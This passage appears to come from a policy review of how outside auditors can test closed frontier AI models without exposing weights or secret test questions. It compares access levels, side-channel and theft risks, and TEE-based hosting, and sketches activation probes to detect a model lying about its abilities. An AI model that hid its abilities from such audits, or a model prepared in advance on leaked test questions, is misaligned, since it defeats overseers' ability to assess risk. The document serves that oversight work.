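The broadest assessment is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It presents the work of a taskforce that held three online workshops between October and December 2025. The workshops and individual consultations involved 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, cybersecurity and government. Google supported the project. The report covers only closed models and leaves out testing by regulators and law enforcement.

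Its central table, the Access–Risk Matrix, rates eight kinds of access against eight risks. "High" means that the access is a primary route for an attack that would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps the attacker in a meaningful way, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. By these definitions, the ratings describe how useful the access would be to an attacker, and say little about how often attacks happen. Three of the eight kinds matter most here:

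| Risk | Reading model internals | Compute infrastructure | Evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | Medium | Low |
| Bypassing safeguards | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Accidental exposure | High | Medium | High |
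| Stolen credentials | Medium | High | Medium |
| Access persistence | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |

Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how the developer built a model to make a similar one. Weaponisation means using the model to cause real harm, and access persistence means an account still works after the evaluation ends.

The high rating for theft needs careful interpretation because "reading model internals" covers both weights and activations. Someone who can read the weights can copy the model directly. An auditor who sees only activations is in the same row, but would find it much harder to reconstruct a large model from them.

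The matrix lists side channels only under compute infrastructure, as a way of stealing the model. The timing experiments give little support for that risk, since they revealed lengths, topics and parts of answers but never recovered any weights. They suggest that prompts and answers are at greater risk than weights, but this part of the matrix doesn't mention them.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and say some of the threats are hypothetical. They use citations in the matrix to show how strong the evidence is for each risk. The rows for compute infrastructure and evaluation data contain no citations, so those ratings probably rest on the experts' opinions.

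The report does not cover other tenants on the same hardware. Its attackers exploit access that a developer has given to an evaluator, for example by stealing the evaluator's password. None of its risk categories covers a developer who reads an evaluator's questions and prepares the model for them. The matrix can help a developer decide what to let an auditor see, but it can't help the auditor decide whether part of a GPU is safe enough or a whole server is necessary.

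*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) addresses shared machines more directly. It rates threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and one for how much the threat depends on malicious intent. Data exposure through a shared testing environment gets a 2 on both, because a wrong setting can expose one team's evaluation data to another without an attack. Side channels get a 5 on both, the level of a well-funded state campaign.

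The low placement of shared environments fits the public record, in which ordinary mistakes have exposed data and nobody has confirmed a theft through a GPU side channel. The placement of side channels may be about right for an attacker who starts with no access to the machine, but it looks too high for a co-located user. Research teams have inferred the topic of a question by running an ordinary program on the same GPU, which doesn't take a state's resources.

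### What an auditor can ask to see

The risk also depends on how much access the auditor needs. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine what evaluators can do with a model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, including from versions without safety training; written reasoning; the option to turn filters off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt and the main safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
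| AL2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, the probabilities of words and the filters' responses | Also the developer's testing methods and the model's settings | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | Also all activations and gradients, and training towards any goal | Also details of the training data and full internal test reports | A very large jump, or a setup that reliably protects the model's secrets |

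The first two levels allow at least 20 business days for testing, and the third allows more. Charnock and colleagues report that in practice, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

The paper matches the three levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The double-blind test of Gemini later that year gave evaluators only prompts and answers, so it didn't test white-box access either.

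Sources differ on whether AL2 access includes activations. Charnock and colleagues list some activations under grey-box access, but their definition of AL2 omits them and their definition of AL3 includes all of them. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same levels but allow "selected activations" at AL2. An auditor who needs activations should therefore specify the layers and tokens in the agreement, because "AL2 access" might not include any activations.

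*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of a different kind, based on how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. The first takes a few weeks and relies on black-box access to one system. The second takes months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and interviews. The third includes white-box access as part of an engagement lasting several years. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the first level costs about $300,000 to $600,000, the second $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year, all "with very high uncertainty". An auditor who wants activations for a single test would not need everything in the third level, so the price of that level is a poor guide to what the test would cost.

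### Theft risk against necessary testing

Developers have good reasons to be careful with model weights. A report on protecting them by the US research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief who had the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer could not undo the theft.

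RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with secrets other than weights, namely the techniques and know-how that make one company's models better than another's. Such an insight can leak in a short conversation or when someone sees a screen, so limiting how much data an auditor can download won't protect it. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another.

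Evaluators reply that tests that are too shallow can miss the dangers they are meant to detect. Tlaie and Farrell say that testing a model only through its answers is like doing biology without a microscope. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, outside evaluators often have few resources and a limited view of how companies develop their models. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of its report is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation".

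Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Developers may also find secrecy convenient when a test could embarrass them or delay a release. Many of the people who argue for more access evaluate models for a living or hope to. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, has a lead author who works at AVERI, the auditing institute that took part in the Gemini trial.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an auditor can study a model without being able to copy it. The RUSI report's closest example is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. Someone then published the complete model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending auditors the weights, but a much weaker one against what Charnock and colleagues recommend, which is to show auditors activations through a controlled interface while the weights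 stay on the server.

Such an interface still puts architecture and know-how at risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size. But a developer can limit this risk by approving a few measurements instead of unlimited access, and it has no comparable control once it has handed over a copy. Refusing all access to internals therefore seems hard to justify by the risk of theft alone, at least for a model whose abilities are worrying enough to need the test.

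*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that if a company denies access without an adequate reason, the auditor should treat the refusal as grounds for a less favourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would give developers a reason to look for a secure way to provide access, though it would have little effect on a company that can do without an audit.

### Guidance on isolating weights and test data

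RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 staff at leading AI companies. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which summarises the report, says it identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and sets out five levels of security. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces part of the list of attacks, including side channels, eavesdropping and ways into networks that have no outside connection. The list also includes armed break-ins, so it covers far more than snooping by a colleague on a neighbouring GPU.

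For shared research, the most useful advice in RAND's 2024 report is about interfaces. RAND notes that most people who use a model's weights don't need to read them freely. A "copy-resistant" interface lets them run the model without giving them access to the weights. The report deals only with theft, copying and imitation of weights, so its advice doesn't cover an auditor's questions.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a stricter design for models that the most capable states might try to steal. Engineers would divide the facility into separate parts and connect them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND says companies could build such centres with existing technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The centres' limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted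 physical access would make exploratory research difficult.

There is less guidance on protecting the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for evaluation environments that protect the developer's secrets and also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests. It suggests using "clean rooms" like those in company mergers, where a separate team analyses confidential files in an isolated space and takes no part in decisions that could create a conflict of interest. Auditors might also use monitored devices or work at the developer's offices.

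Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site work in principle but call it "currently unfeasible" as a general rule, because countries may fear espionage and no international body oversees such visits. They still encourage voluntary visits. On-site work mainly helps the developer, which can watch what the auditor takes away. The developer can still see the auditor's questions if they run on its ordinary servers.

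Hurel and colleagues also recommend that evaluators have rules for storing, sending and retaining transcripts, that accounts expire automatically, and that contracts require the destruction of data. These measures are cheap and address the kinds of mistake that have caused leaks. They would be worth having in any of the arrangements below.

### Five arrangements compared

The table applies to cases that involve both a confidential model and secret test questions. A TEE is a form of protection rather than a hosting location, so it can run in a public cloud or on the developer's own servers.

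| Arrangement | What it leaves exposed | To whom | Cost or loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research service | Prompts, experiment code, activations and the confidential weights | The host; other users if the separation fails | Low cost per user; only models that the host has loaded |
| Shared GPU divided by MIG | On an H100, the model's identity and some lengths; potentially everything after a software flaw | Other users of the GPU; the operator can read all of it | Low cost; the model must fit in part of one GPU |
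| Dedicated server in a public cloud | Questions, activations and weights | The cloud company, and whoever controls the rented server | Payment for idle GPUs; one side must trust the other with its secret |
| Developer's own cluster | Questions, activations and the auditor's methods | The developer's staff and other internal users | No separate hosting; the developer controls the software and the choice of model |
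| TEE | Running time, approximate lengths and whatever results leave; more if the approved code is faulty | The operator, and whoever receives the results | Slower work, mostly fixed code, and a long review |

NDIF, the shared research service, is a sensible choice for public models and ordinary prompts. Tlaie and Farrell name it as an example of technology that can make deeper audits secure, but they describe no test of it, and it is unclear from NDIF's own documents how well it hides one user's work from another. A researcher who would lose little time or credit from a leak may reasonably accept that uncertainty.

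MIG suits a group that wants to run small models and can tolerate others learning roughly what it is doing. CENSUS, a security company, assessed protected GPUs in the cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* and found that their support for MIG was incomplete. An auditor should therefore expect to pay for at least one whole GPU, rather than save money by combining MIG with a TEE.

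A dedicated server removes most of the danger from co-located users, but the auditor and developer still have to decide who controls it. If the auditor rents it, the developer has to send the weights, and if the developer rents it, the auditor has to send the questions. OpenMined describes every evaluation of a proprietary model before the 2026 trial as a choice between these two risks. A dedicated server works best for a public model, where only the questions are secret and the auditor can keep them on a server it rents.

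When an audit runs on the developer's own cluster, the weights stay where they are and the auditor may get the fullest access to the model's internals. But the auditor has to take the developer's word about which model is running. Tinfoil (2026), which sells a confidential computing service, points out that auditors using a TEE can verify that they are testing the correct weights.

Of the five, only a TEE is designed to protect each side's secret from the other. CENSUS found that basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but that customers could not read the source code of some of the start-up software whose hash they were checking. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), which covers a service that handles private messages inside TEEs, concludes that developers must include everything critical in the attestation and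 never trust data outside it. A matching hash gives an auditor no assurance about a settings file that the hash doesn't cover.

### An auditor who needs activations from an unreleased model

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 secret questions, each 1,000 tokens long, and wants to know whether an unreleased model lies about its abilities. The answers alone may not show this, so the auditor also needs activations. If the model has the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 70B, its weights take up 140 GB and its layer outputs take up 1.3 MB per token.

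MIG is ruled out because the model needs more than one 80 GB GPU. Renting a server would let the auditor keep the questions from the developer, but the developer would have to give the auditor an unreleased model, and the LLaMA case shows the risk of doing that. A shared research service would need the weights too. A developer might eventually trust a neutral host with them, but the host would also have to show that other users couldn't read the questions.

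That leaves the developer's cluster and a TEE. The cluster is easier to arrange and gives the auditor more freedom to experiment, but the developer would receive the questions as plain text. The auditor could use them once and would then have to assume that the developer knew them.

A TEE in another company's cloud fits this case best, provided the auditor decides in advance what to measure. Saving every layer's output for every token would produce 1.3 TB, more than nine times the size of the weights, and the developer would have good reason to refuse to release that much data. The auditor may not need it all, because a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) might work from one layer's output at the last token of each question. That output is 8,192 numbers, or 16 KB, per question and 16 MB for the whole test. If the probe runs inside the TEE and releases only a two-byte score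 per question, the total data leaving the TEE falls to 2 KB.

The auditor could divide the work into three steps:

1. Develop the method with public examples and an open model on a shared research service. A leak there might reveal the auditor's approach but not the secret questions.
2. Train the probe on the unreleased model inside the TEE, again with public examples. This step is necessary because a probe trained on one model generally won't work on another.
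3. Agree on the final code with the developer, then run the secret questions once and send the scores to the auditor.

This plan limits the auditor, who can't examine another layer without a new approval if the scores look strange. Agreeing on a few extra layers beforehand would help, but it would make the review longer. The scores could also be wrong if the probe had learned something from the public examples that doesn't carry over to the secret ones, and the auditor would have fewer ways to detect this.

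Computing time is a smaller problem. Going by the timings from Pour Demain's trial, a test that takes an hour in ordinary use would take nearly five hours with activation copying in a TEE. Even on an expensive server, four extra hours would cost little compared with the hundreds of thousands of dollars that *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates for a basic audit.

The developer might still refuse or insist on running the TEE in its own data centre, which would leave it in physical control of the server, as Google was in the Gemini trial. An auditor might accept this for questions that are costly to replace, but probably not for questions that would be dangerous if they leaked.

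If the developer allows access to activations only on its ordinary cluster, the auditor can divide the questions. For example, the auditor could run 200 on the cluster to study the model's internals, and treat them as disclosed from then on. The other 800 could go through a TEE as black-box questions, an arrangement Google has already accepted for one model. The auditor would then have evidence from inside the model for only a fifth of the questions, and would have to write 200 new ones before the next audit.
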